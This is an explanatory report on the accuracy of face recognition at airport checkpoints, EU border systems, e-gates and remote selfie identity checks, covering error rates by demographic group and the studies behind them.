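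The answer depends on both the assumed FNMR and the assumed share of impostors. With an FNMR of 2 per cent, as the DHS result for Black volunteers would suggest, 40,000 honest people would be flagged. If the FNMR stayed at its original value but impostors were a hundred times as common, there would be 200 of them among 4,200 alarms, and more than 19 in 20 of the people flagged would still be honest. Better software has a limited effect, because halving the original FNMR would still leave 2,000 false alarms, with at most two impostors to find.

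Four thousand alarms a day are not many for a whole country. They average ten at each of 400 airports, and if an officer needs half a minute for each one, the national total is about 33 hours of work. The difficulty is that officers would learn to expect false alarms. Someone who handles 20 alarms every working day would meet an impostor about once in 100 days, and all the other alarms would be false.

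A mismatch is still informative, because it raises the chance that a traveller is an impostor 500-fold, from one in a million to about one in 2,000. An officer makes far better use of the time by looking carefully at the 4,000 people flagged than by glancing quickly at all 2 million.

### Why the security benefit is unknown

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and TSA has no real one. It does not count the impostors its cameras have caught or missed.

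Missed impostors are hard to count under any system, because the record of an impostor whom the software accepts looks the same as an honest traveller's. TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov that the machines delete photographs after a match and do not normally store data. This protects travellers' privacy but removes evidence that would later show whether the checks work. The officials added that TSA can switch on logging for tests and does some limited testing in the field.

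CBP publishes a running total of impostors caught by its own checks, which by the mid-2020s had reached roughly 2,000 among several hundred million travellers, or a few per million. That suggests the invented figure is at least the right order of magnitude for a border. It is weaker evidence for a domestic checkpoint, where people have different reasons for using someone else's ID. The total also leaves out everyone who got through, and it does not separate impostors whom only the software noticed from those whom an officer would have stopped anyway.

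To measure the benefit of face checks, TSA would need to compare how often officers miss impostors with and without the machine. It could send testers through checkpoints with other people's genuine IDs, including some belonging to people who resemble the testers. Without such a trial, a claim that face checks make flying safer rests on the matcher's low false match rate (FMR) in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

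The benefit also depends on what the ID check is for. TSA screens passengers' names against watchlists before they fly, and the check at the desk confirms that the passenger is the person named. If an impostor's real name isn't on a watchlist, stopping him may do little for the flight's safety, although it may well expose another crime.

### Officers compared with software

The alternative to the software is a person comparing a face with a photograph, and people are bad at this with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs on ID cards with the people who presented them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the cards that showed somebody else and rejected 6 per cent of the genuine ones. On a similar task they did no better than students, and years of experience made no difference.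 Some officers were very accurate, so the researchers recommended selecting staff for this ability.

Officers make even more mistakes when they have to check a list of similar faces produced by software. White, Dunn and colleagues studied this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database for faces similar to the applicant's, and a person then decided whether any of them was the applicant. Students got more than half of the decisions wrong for adult faces and more than 60 per cent wrong for children. Passport officers who used the system every day performed about the same. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points, but they don't staff airport desks.

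The task was so hard partly because the software had already removed the easy cases, leaving a list of people who all looked like the applicant. The same problem is a risk in any system where software sorts first and a person makes the final decision, because the person sees mainly the faces that are hardest to tell apart.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared people and software in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018). They chose 20 difficult pairs of photographs, and each participant rated how likely each pair was to show the same person. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

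| Who or what compared the faces | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Untrained people with unusual talent ("super-recognisers") | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers, who do quicker checks at work | 0.87 |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

In two years the software improved from the level of a student to that of a good examiner. The professionals also had three months to finish, while a checkpoint officer has a few seconds. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise ranking, but algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017 and there is no reason to think that people have. Current software is very probably better than the officer at the desk at matching ordinary photographs of strangers. Grother suggests that identical twins may be an exception.

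The best result in that experiment came from averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm. This worked because the two ratings were made independently. At a checkpoint, the officer usually sees the algorithm's result first, so the two judgments are no longer independent. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin tested the effect of this in *Human-algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020) by giving some of their 376 volunteers an earlier verdict on each pair of faces. The volunteers could tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones equally well, but the label "same person" or "different people" shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. It made no difference whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or another person.

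People may also overrule the machine when it is right. In *Trust in Automation and the Accuracy of Human-algorithm Teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock showed 160 participants the decisions of a simulated system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Most participants became more accurate, but on average they remained less accurate than the system alone, because overruling it introduced more errors than it corrected.

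In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014), Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed a larger share of mismatched face pairs when these made up 10 per cent of the total than when they made up half. Letting people take a second look did not eliminate this effect. An airport officer who reviews the software's alarms works with one impostor in 2,000, a much lower rate than any in that experiment.

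These human errors limit how well the whole check can work. Suppose the software flags practically every impostor, and officers then wave through 14 per cent of those impostors, as the Australian officers did with live cardholders. About one impostor in seven would still get in, and cutting the software's false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million would barely change that. The real share could be lower, because an alarm may make an officer more careful, or higher, because nearly all alarms are false. Nobody has published a measurement from a working checkpoint, so the officer's decision after a mismatch remains the least understood part of the process.

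### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) is a much larger experiment. It replaces passport stamps for non-EU citizens on short visits to 29 European countries, which phased it in over six months from October 2025. On a first visit, the border authority records the traveller's face and four fingerprints. On later visits, it can compare the traveller with that record.

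By summer 2026 some travellers were waiting up to five hours at the border (Lilley 2026, *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours*). That is the worst case, and we can infer little from it about a typical crossing. Stefan Schulte, president of the airports' trade body ACI Europe, spoke of missed flights and warned of a "complete collapse" without an urgent rethink (Ingham 2026, *Stop pretending the EU's new border system works, airports chief tells politicians*). Airports and airlines have an interest in dramatic figures, since they face the angry passengers while governments staff the desks. But the EU also acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots", even as it refused to suspend the system (Corry 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*).

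Even when face matching works well, long queues can form if the procedure becomes slightly slower. In a hypothetical example, ten desks that each take 45 seconds to stamp a traveller's passport can handle 800 people an hour. If enrolment doubles the time to 90 seconds, they can handle 400. If 600 people arrive every hour for four hours, stamping leaves no lasting queue, but with enrolment the queue grows by 200 people an hour. After four hours, the last person in line has 800 people ahead and a two-hour wait.

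Capture failures make queues longer. If one traveller in ten needs a second attempt that takes another 90 seconds, the average time rises from 90 to 99 seconds, and the last person's wait rises from two hours to about 2.6 because each extra second at an overloaded desk delays everyone behind. Delays should ease somewhat as more visitors return with a face and fingerprints already on file, although holiday airports will always have many first-time visitors.

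Authorities have responded to overload by not collecting biometrics. They reported having to switch the system off when it was overwhelmed, according to Macdonald (2026) in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*. This keeps people moving, but a visitor who enters without giving a face image or fingerprints has nothing on file to compare, so the exit check cannot show that the same person left. The visitor also still has to enrol later, which moves some of the delay to another day.

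The legal allowance for such pauses was due to end on 6 September 2026. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension, but Frontex, the EU's border agency, said there would be none (Corry, 2026, *No more opt-outs for airport queues*). In October, European airlines and airports proposed six changes, including simpler biometric checks and more enrolment before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). Enrolling at home would move the slowest step away from the border. But if it relied on unsupervised photographs, it might also fill the database with poorer pictures, which would make every later comparison less reliable.

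There do not seem to be public figures for how often EES fails to capture a usable face or matches one wrongly. This is a serious gap because the system does more than compare a traveller with one record. When it finds no file under the passport details, it can search the biometric records for someone who enrolled under another name. The EU designed the shared matching service behind EES for more than 400 million people. If comparisons were independent, keeping the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.1 per cent in a gallery of that size would require an FMR of one in 400 billion. Fingerprints make that rate far more realistic than faces alone would, but only when the border authority has time to take them properly.

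### Gates without an officer

Passport e-gates have done one-to-one face checks in Europe for well over a decade. In 2015 guidelines, Frontex recommended a false accept rate of at most 0.1 per cent and a false reject rate of at most 5 per cent. A gate that only just met these limits would turn away 15 honest people from a flight of 300 and let through one in 1,000 casual impostors.

The error limits in the guidelines now look very loose compared with the best results in NIST's tests. A modern gate should do much better than the guidelines require, but an old gate with old software may not. Recent error rates from working gates are hard to find.

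E-gates can also fail all at once. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault stopped the gates at airports across the United Kingdom for several hours, and officers had to check passports by hand. Accuracy tests don't cover this kind of failure. A border authority that cuts its desk staff because the gates work well will have long queues when they fail.

In the United States, TSA is also introducing biometric e-gates, as Liang (2026) reported in September in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*. With CAT-2, an officer sits beside the machine and can notice that a young man is carrying an older man's licence, even if the screen shows a match. If a gate opens by itself, a traveller who is falsely matched goes straight through. The match threshold therefore matters more, as does liveness detection, because nobody may be close enough to notice a mask. A likely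 advantage is that officers can spend their time on the travellers the gate rejects.

Global Entry portals currently make travellers stop and line themselves up with the camera. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) describes CBP's plan to capture their faces as they walk instead. This would lose much of what makes a border photograph easy to match. People blur in the image as they walk, and they look at their phones and turn towards their children, which takes them well outside Grother's capture envelope. The one advantage of video is that the software can pick the best of many frames.

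Walk-through systems also have to link each face to the right traveller. DHS tested this in 2022 by sending small groups of volunteers past commercial cameras. Matching worked well, but some camera systems needed improvement, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. If a system misses one member of a family of four, an officer has to work out which one before the family walks on to collect their bags.

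CBP could compare the new cameras with the old portals by running them side by side for a few months and counting, for each age group and skin tone, how many people each system fails to photograph and how many it fails to match. It could use the portals' 97 per cent for travellers aged 18 to 30 as a benchmark for the new cameras.

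## Do error rates differ by race, sex and age, and why?

Error rates differ between groups, but the two kinds of error have different causes. False non-matches, in which the software fails to recognise someone, mostly come from poor photographs, and cameras photograph some groups worse than others. False matches, in which it treats two people as the same person, are more common in some groups even when every photograph is excellent. According to NIST, false match rates differ between groups much more than false non-match rates do. Leading algorithms generally make more false matches among women, people from Africa and Asia, the old and the very young.

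False non-matches get more attention than false matches because the person affected notices them. Travellers have to see an officer if a gate rejects them, but they have no way of knowing whether many strangers could also use their passport. The DHS tests with volunteers counted people whom a system failed to photograph or match, so they provide little evidence about false matches.

### Missed matches and the camera

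NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's page of results on group differences, lists lighting and camera height as two causes of missed matches. Dark skin reflects less light than fair skin, so if a camera sets its exposure for a bright background, a dark-skinned face may be too dark for its features to show clearly. Strong light can wash out the features of a fair-skinned face. In both cases the template holds less information about the person, and the score against their passport photograph falls.

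A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. Grother describes a capture envelope that allows the head to tilt up or down by only about 5 degrees. For someone who stands one metre away and looks straight ahead, a camera 9 centimetres above or below the face reaches that limit. Women are shorter than men on average, so a badly placed camera can produce a gap in error rates between the sexes even if the matcher is equally accurate for both.

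Misses caused by ageing also differ by sex. In Grother's test of searches 10 to 15 years after enrolment, the software found men more reliably than women, except among people enrolled as teenagers.

For adults with good photographs, the rate of missed matches differs little between groups in absolute terms. The best software wrongly rejects 14 in 10,000 honest travellers on visa and border photographs, so a group with twice that rate would have 14 more people in 10,000 sent to an officer.

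### False matches with good photographs

To compare false matches fairly, NIST uses high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Lighting and head angle are good for everyone, but the false match rate (FMR) varies widely between groups. This is because similarity scores between strangers are higher in some groups, while the same threshold applies to all.

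Error rates differ partly because of how developers train the software. A network learns the features that distinguish the people in its training photographs. If few of those people are West African, the network learns little about how to tell West Africans apart, and their templates end up close together. NIST adds that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false matches across groups.

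A small shift in scores can cause a large gap in FMR. Suppose that scores between strangers follow a bell curve and that the threshold gives one group an FMR of one in a million. If another group's scores are higher by three-quarters of a standard deviation, its FMR is about 30 in a million. Most pairs of strangers in both groups still score far below the threshold. The gap comes from the few highest scores, so a test needs a great many pairs to detect it.

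If a group's similarity scores run higher both between different people and between two photographs of the same person, its members will have more false matches but fewer false non-matches than another group at the same threshold. NIST illustrates this with two groups. A gate can therefore be quicker but less secure for some travellers.

The best evidence that training contributes to these gaps is that the pattern changes with the developer. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have a low FMR on Chinese faces, whereas many other algorithms have a high one. If Chinese faces were simply harder to tell apart, that should not happen. But training data may not explain everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report, notes that researchers do not yet know which aspects of appearance account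 for the gaps. Skin tone and facial structure are candidates.

Some critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every possible defect, but points out that the gaps in false match rates appear even in images without defects. Poor images might widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm.

### False match rates by country, sex and age

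NIST's first large report on these differences, in December 2019, covered over 100 algorithms. It found that false match rates differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred or more, and that the differences varied widely by algorithm. Newer algorithms still show this pattern.

In June 2026 Grother showed results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. NIST had set the algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 33,000. The table gives the FMR for pairs of strangers who share sex, age group and country of birth.

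| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Women aged 20 or under, born in Kenya | 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65, born in Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

Another chart in the same talk gives 1 in 16,000 for the Polish men. By either figure, the software confuses two elderly Nigerian women more than 200 times as often as two young Polish men. These figures are for one algorithm, and other products have larger or smaller gaps.

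Error rates also differ between groups in searches. NIST used high-quality pictures from visa-style applications to search a gallery of 349,746 people photographed at border crossings. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent (1 in 500) of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a match. In one result Grother points to, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women at that threshold returned another East Asian woman, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

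The result for East Asian women is fairly typical. Grother's chart covers 38 algorithms, including products from IDEMIA, NEC and SenseTime. For 29 of them, the rate for East Asian women is between about 3 and 16 per cent.

But the gap between East Asian and Eastern European women in the chart is partly due to the number of each in the gallery. One in 16 is about 31 times the 0.2 per cent for Eastern European women, but the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. With 3.4 times as many people to be confused with, an East Asian woman would get more false matches even if the software were equally good at telling women apart in both groups. Since nearly all false matches are within a group, dividing 31 by 3.4 gives a rough estimate of the gap due to the software itself, about ninefold.

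The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so they had fewer chances of a false match. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate implied by the search results was about 60 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women and 125 times higher than for Eastern European men.

The gap in error rates between groups varies greatly by algorithm. In one NIST example, about 40 per cent of searches for East Asian women returned a wrong match. This false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times that of Eastern European women. In another example, no group had more than three times the Eastern European women's rate.

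NIST's racial groups are only approximate. It has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The results therefore do not directly measure error rates for Black Americans or British Asians. The Federation of American Scientists raises a similar concern about studies that treat Black people as one group, since Black people in the United States may have different features from people in East Africa.

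### Impostors who resemble the passport holder

An impostor is much more likely to pass a face check using the passport of someone of the same sex, age and origin. In Grother's results for Innovatrics, the false match rate for two young men was about one in a million or lower when one came from Poland and the other from Ghana or Vietnam. When both came from Ghana, it was 1 in 1,550, or roughly 650 times higher.

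Few impostors would choose a passport at random, so a false match rate (FMR) averaged over all pairs of strangers makes a gate look more secure than it is.

An impostor with many documents to choose from has a further advantage. Suppose that a criminal group holds 1,000 passports of young Ghanaian men and can test a customer's face against all of them. If the comparisons are independent and the FMR is 1 in 1,550, the chance that at least one passport works is

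1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000 ≈ 48%.

With an FMR of 1 in 24,000, as for the Polish men, it is about 4 per cent. The example assumes that the criminals have the same software and threshold as the gate, which they may not. Even so, the difference in FMR matters much more for an organised impostor than for a casual one.

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used artificial faces to test how matchers handle look-alikes. For 74 to 84 per cent of the look-alike pairs, the score was more typical of two pictures of the same person than of pictures of two different people. The image generator tended to make faces too similar, so real look-alikes may be easier to tell apart. No public test seems to measure how often a working gate accepts an impostor chosen for resembling the passport holder.

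### A thirtyfold gap in a search

One reason an FMR as low as 30 in a million matters is that small rates add up over the many comparisons in a search. NIST says that some people responded to its 2019 report by asking why such small numbers mattered.

Suppose that the FMR is 1 in a million for group A and 30 in a million for group B. If a person from group A who is not enrolled walks past a camera linked to a gallery of 1,000 people from group A, the chance of a false match is about 0.1 per cent. For a person from group B and a gallery of 1,000 people from group B, it is

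1 − (1 − 0.00003)^1,000 ≈ 3%.

Out of 10,000 such passers-by from each group, the system would wrongly flag about 10 people from group A and 296 from group B.

Most galleries are mixed, and then the number of people from each group matters too. When the result is small, the FPIR for a person from group *i* is approximately

FPIR*ᵢ* ≈ *n*₁ × FMR*ᵢ*₁ + *n*₂ × FMR*ᵢ*₂ + …,

where *n*₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery and FMR*ᵢ*₁ is the rate at which the software confuses people from group *i* with people from group 1. Rates between different groups are usually so low that a person's own group supplies nearly all of the total.

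NIST gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the system never matches a woman to a man. Among people who are not enrolled, a search returns a false match for 18 per cent of women and 0.8 per cent of men. Unenrolled women are more than 20 times as likely as unenrolled men to be falsely matched, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

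A mixed gallery can also hide the problem. If the gallery of 1,000 holds 967 people from group A and 33 from group B, the FPIR is about 0.1 per cent for both groups, because group B's smaller numbers offset its higher FMR. An airline that tested the software on a flight with this mix would see no difference between the groups. On a flight full of people from group B, the rate for that group would be about 30 times higher.

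In 2024 Grother called searches of this kind a potential hazard for paperless travel, because some algorithms produce many more false matches for women and for people from certain countries. The threshold adds to the risk because operators often use the developer's recommended setting, which may be based on a different mix of people. NIST warns that false matches will then be more common than expected if the operator enrols and searches a group with a higher false match rate.

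### Measuring the gap between groups

To compare products, testers reduce the error rates of many groups to a single number. NIST measures each algorithm's FMR for 50 groups, made up of five regions, five age bands and two sexes, and publishes several summaries of the spread. Three of the main ones are:

- **Worst-to-best ratio:** the highest group FMR divided by the lowest. It is 1 if all groups have the same rate.
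- **Worst-to-mean ratio:** the highest group FMR divided by the average. The average may be the ordinary arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which for *K* groups is the *K*th root of their rates multiplied together.
- **Gini coefficient:** a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and moves towards 1 as false matches concentrate in one group.

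For *K* groups with rates *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, the Gini coefficient is

*G* = (sum of |*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*K* × sum of all *eᵢ*).

These measures can disagree about which product is fairer. The table shows two invented systems, with rates in false matches per million comparisons.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst-to-best | Worst-to-mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
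| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

For system A, three pairs of groups differ by 9 and the other three do not differ. The formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 54 / (2 × 4 × 31) = 0.22.

System B is fairer by the worst-to-best ratio, but system A is fairer by the other two measures. System A's ratio is high only because it is unusually accurate for group 1. Its worst-off groups have half the false match rate of system B's worst-off group, so most buyers should prefer it. Also, when the lowest rate is close to zero, one or two extra false matches in the best group can change the ratio greatly.

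None of the three measures shows whether a system is accurate. A system that wrongly matches half of all strangers in every group would get a perfect result on all three. A buyer therefore also needs the worst group's actual error rate at the threshold it plans to use.

### Tests of general-purpose AI models

A test of AI models that were not built for face recognition shows that a fairness score can be badly misleading. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) gave nine models pairs of face pictures and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each pair was to show the same person. Eight were general-purpose models that accept both text and images, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces. All were open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading AI systems.

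The researchers measured accuracy by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50 per cent. They measured how unevenly errors were spread across groups by the Gini coefficient, which is lower when the spread is more even. On Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian pairs, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest equal error rate, 29 per cent, but the highest Gini coefficient, 0.29. Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.02, because it was close to guessing for every group, with an equal error rate of 49 per cent.

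The group with the highest error rate also depended on the photo collection. On RFW, all eight models that gave usable scores had their highest equal error rate for African faces. On another collection, IJB-C, five of the eight had their highest rate for Caucasian faces. A ranking of groups from one collection may therefore not hold for another, at least for models as inaccurate as these.

None of the models is accurate enough to use at a checkpoint. Even on the IJB-C dataset, where they did better, the best model rejected nearly three-quarters of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Larger models may well be more accurate, but Öztürk and colleagues did not test any.

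### Surveillance pictures

Specialised matchers show wider gaps on some kinds of picture than on others. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated passport photographs, CCTV stills and simulated video of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. He ran eight matchers on the pictures, including one commercial product in forensic use. For each type of picture, he set a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 across all groups.

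Ancestry groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, however, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people of Afro-Caribbean, Southeast Asian or South Asian ancestry, while Europeans had almost none. The order of the groups was largely the same across matchers. Image quality explained little of the gap, since correcting for quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

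Artificial faces are a poor way to measure the size of these gaps, because the generator made faces in some groups more alike than in others. Geradts had to discard 70 per cent of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, but only 26 per cent of the Northern European ones. When he used a second generator, one of his main measures of bias fell by roughly half. So he also tested real photographs. On a collection of 65,000 adult faces, the commercial product's false match rate (FMR) was almost nine times higher for Indian faces than for white faces, and 2.5 times higher for women than for men.

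Geradts's result for passport photographs seems to contradict NIST's, but NIST's evidence is stronger on this point because it uses real portraits and a threshold more than 30 times stricter. Geradts used artificial portraits and a fairly loose threshold. In his own tests on RFW, which has fairly good photographs of real people, the highest group false match rate was 6 to 19 times the lowest.

In court, the gaps affect the strength of evidence. Forensic scientists convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the pictures show the same person than if they show two different people. Geradts found that using one conversion for everybody overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes.

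CBP plans to use walk-through cameras at checkpoints. If their pictures are more like CCTV stills than passport photographs, the gaps in false match rates between demographic groups may widen there too. A test at today's gates, where travellers stand still, would not show this.

### Remedies

Better lighting and adjustable cameras are the easiest remedy for missed matches. An operator can set the exposure for the face rather than the background and use a camera that moves to the traveller's height. These changes improve everyone's photograph without requiring anyone to know the traveller's race or sex. But they cannot remove differences in false-match rates between groups that appear even with excellent portraits.

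Developers can reduce those gaps by adding more pictures of under-represented groups to their training data. This is difficult because, as a Federation of American Scientists report notes, developers typically collect huge numbers of pictures from the internet and cannot easily tell who is in them. One widely used academic collection has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures, and companies rarely publish details of their own collections. People of mixed ancestry also do not fit neatly into the groups that a developer might try to balance. The report concludes that in the near term it may be practical to reduce the bias but not to eliminate it.

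An operator that cannot retrain the software can raise the threshold for everyone. NIST recommends setting it to limit false matches in the group with the highest rate. For the Innovatrics algorithm, the false match rate for elderly Nigerian women would have to fall by a factor of about 460, from 1 in 72 to the overall target of 1 in 33,000. The higher threshold would make the check stricter than intended for all other groups and cause more false non-matches. The increase should be small where photographs are good, because two photographs of the same person then usually score far above the threshold. It will be larger at an unattended kiosk.

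Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In principle, this could give every group the same FMR without making the check stricter for people who already have a low one. If a group's genuine scores are also higher, a higher threshold need not cause its members extra delays.

The practical objection is that the system would have to know which group a person belongs to. A passport gate could read sex, date of birth and often place of birth from the document, but place of birth is a poor guide to ancestry in countries with a lot of migration. Software that guessed race from the face would also make errors.

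Another objection is one of principle, that a government would be holding some travellers to a stricter test because of their origin. Those travellers would be sent to an officer more often unless scores for genuine matches also ran higher in their group. Geradts rejects separate calibration for each group in forensic work because it requires knowing and verifying the suspect's group and brings demographic labels into the evidence. It also did not improve overall accuracy in his study.

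He had more success with a method that needs no labels. The software compares the new photograph with 600 faces of mixed origin, takes the 100 highest scores, subtracts their average from the original score and divides the result by their standard deviation. This lowers all the scores of a face that resembles many strangers, whatever group the person belongs to. On real faces at CCTV quality, the method reduced the ratio of the highest group FMR to the lowest from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

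This adjustment produced misleading evidence for 4 to 7 per cent of pairs of different people in a set of real surveillance pictures, so Geradts advises testing it separately before use. Operators usually cannot add it to a finished product without the developer's help. Most buyers would benefit most from choosing an algorithm with small gaps in error rates between groups and testing it on the people it will check.

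### Are the gaps negligible in the best systems?

There is a reasonable case that demographic differences in error rates need not be a serious problem. NIST describes some algorithms as demographically insensitive and says that some developers have addressed the differences since 2019. In one example, no group had more than three times the reference rate, which shows that large gaps are not inevitable. At a passport gate with a false match rate of one in a million, even a group with 30 times that rate would have a rate of about 1 in 33,000, so a casual impostor from that group would still almost certainly fail.

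The case is weaker for searches, where small error rates add up, and for impostors who choose a document carefully. It also applies to only a few products. Most of the 38 algorithms in Grother's chart have a high false positive rate for East Asian women at a threshold that works well for Eastern European women.

The most accurate product is not necessarily the fairest. Grother shows that an algorithm the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, the most accurate at the time, still had false match rates that varied widely by country, sex and age. In Geradts's study, the newest matcher was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had the largest gap between groups on video. Most rankings are based on the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) at a fixed false match rate (FMR), which doesn't measure these gaps. The top-ranked product may be fair, but an airport needs the results for each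 group to tell.

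## How reliable are remote checks by selfie and identity document?

People who open a bank account or claim a benefit online usually prove their identity by photographing a document and taking a selfie with their phone, without an officer to step in when the software goes wrong, as there is at a checkpoint. In a US government test of five complete products, the best one refused about one genuine person in ten. Later tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) examined the parts of such products separately. Most could match a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence, but few could reliably tell whether the licence was genuine or whether the face belonged to a live person.

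### Three tests in one check

A remote check has to establish that the document is genuine, that the selfie shows the person pictured on it, and that a live person is in front of the camera. Each of these tests guards against a different fraud:

| Attempted fraud | Document test | Face match | Liveness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged licence with the fraudster's own photograph | Should stop it | Passes | Passes |
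| Genuine licence borrowed from someone similar | Passes | Should stop it | Passes |
| Genuine stolen licence and a picture of its owner | Passes | Passes | Should stop it |

In every row, the fraudster can get through even if two of the three tests work perfectly. A flawless face matcher doesn't stop someone with the forged licence, because the face on it is the fraudster's own. One weak test is therefore enough to let a fraudster through, and the fraudster can choose which test to attack.

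Honest applicants have to pass all three tests, so each test adds to their chance of being wrongly rejected. If each test accepts 95 per cent of honest applicants and the errors are independent, the whole check accepts 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, and rejects about one in seven.

Before its 2025 tests, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration and calculated how 3,024 combinations of products would perform. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46 per cent of genuine users, and that fewer than 1 per cent of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC, an American contractor, runs the laboratory that did the tests and also sells testing, so it gains when buyers worry. But Arun Vemury,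 the DHS official in charge, gave a similar account in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025), where he said that only 5 per cent of combinations let through at least 90 per cent of genuine users. The median reflects combinations that include some very poor products, which a careful buyer would avoid.

### The GSA study

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's login service, ran a study to find out whether remote checks shut some groups out of public services. It tested complete products, with people using their own phones in their own surroundings. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 participants, whom GSA recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants photographed an identity card and took a selfie for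 each of five commercial products, in random order, without learning whether they had passed.

The study measured the false rejection rate, the share of genuine people with genuine documents whom each product rejected for any reason. It refers to the products by invented names.

| Product | False rejection rate | Margin for comparing groups | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
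| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black people and people with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None reported |

The researchers used the margin to decide whether a group's rate differed from the overall rate by more than chance would explain. It does not mean that Marmot's overall rate might be anywhere from 6 to 15 per cent. They set the margin by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the participants and recording how far the furthest group deviated in each.

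The margins are wide, so a product could treat groups quite differently and still count as equitable. Marmot could have refused 7 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of another, and Badger's margin would allow an even larger gap. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and for that group Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all came close to the upper limit. The problem the study found in Dingo may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

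The true rejection rates may be higher, because the analysis left out people who gave up before finishing all five products. Fatima and colleagues suspect that those people were less comfortable with the technology.

The study also did not report how many frauds each product caught. GSA included some known fraudulent attempts in the test so that companies could not simply accept everyone, but the published rates exclude those attempts. Marmot may have refused the fewest people because its software was better or because its settings were more lenient.

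Face matching probably caused only a small part of these refusals. Three of the five products used face algorithms that NIST had tested, and Marmot's rate is 75 times NIST's lowest false non-match rate for visa and border photographs. GSA said in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* that it would look at which step failed most often and whether people with newer phones did better, but the 2024 analysis left the causes for later work.

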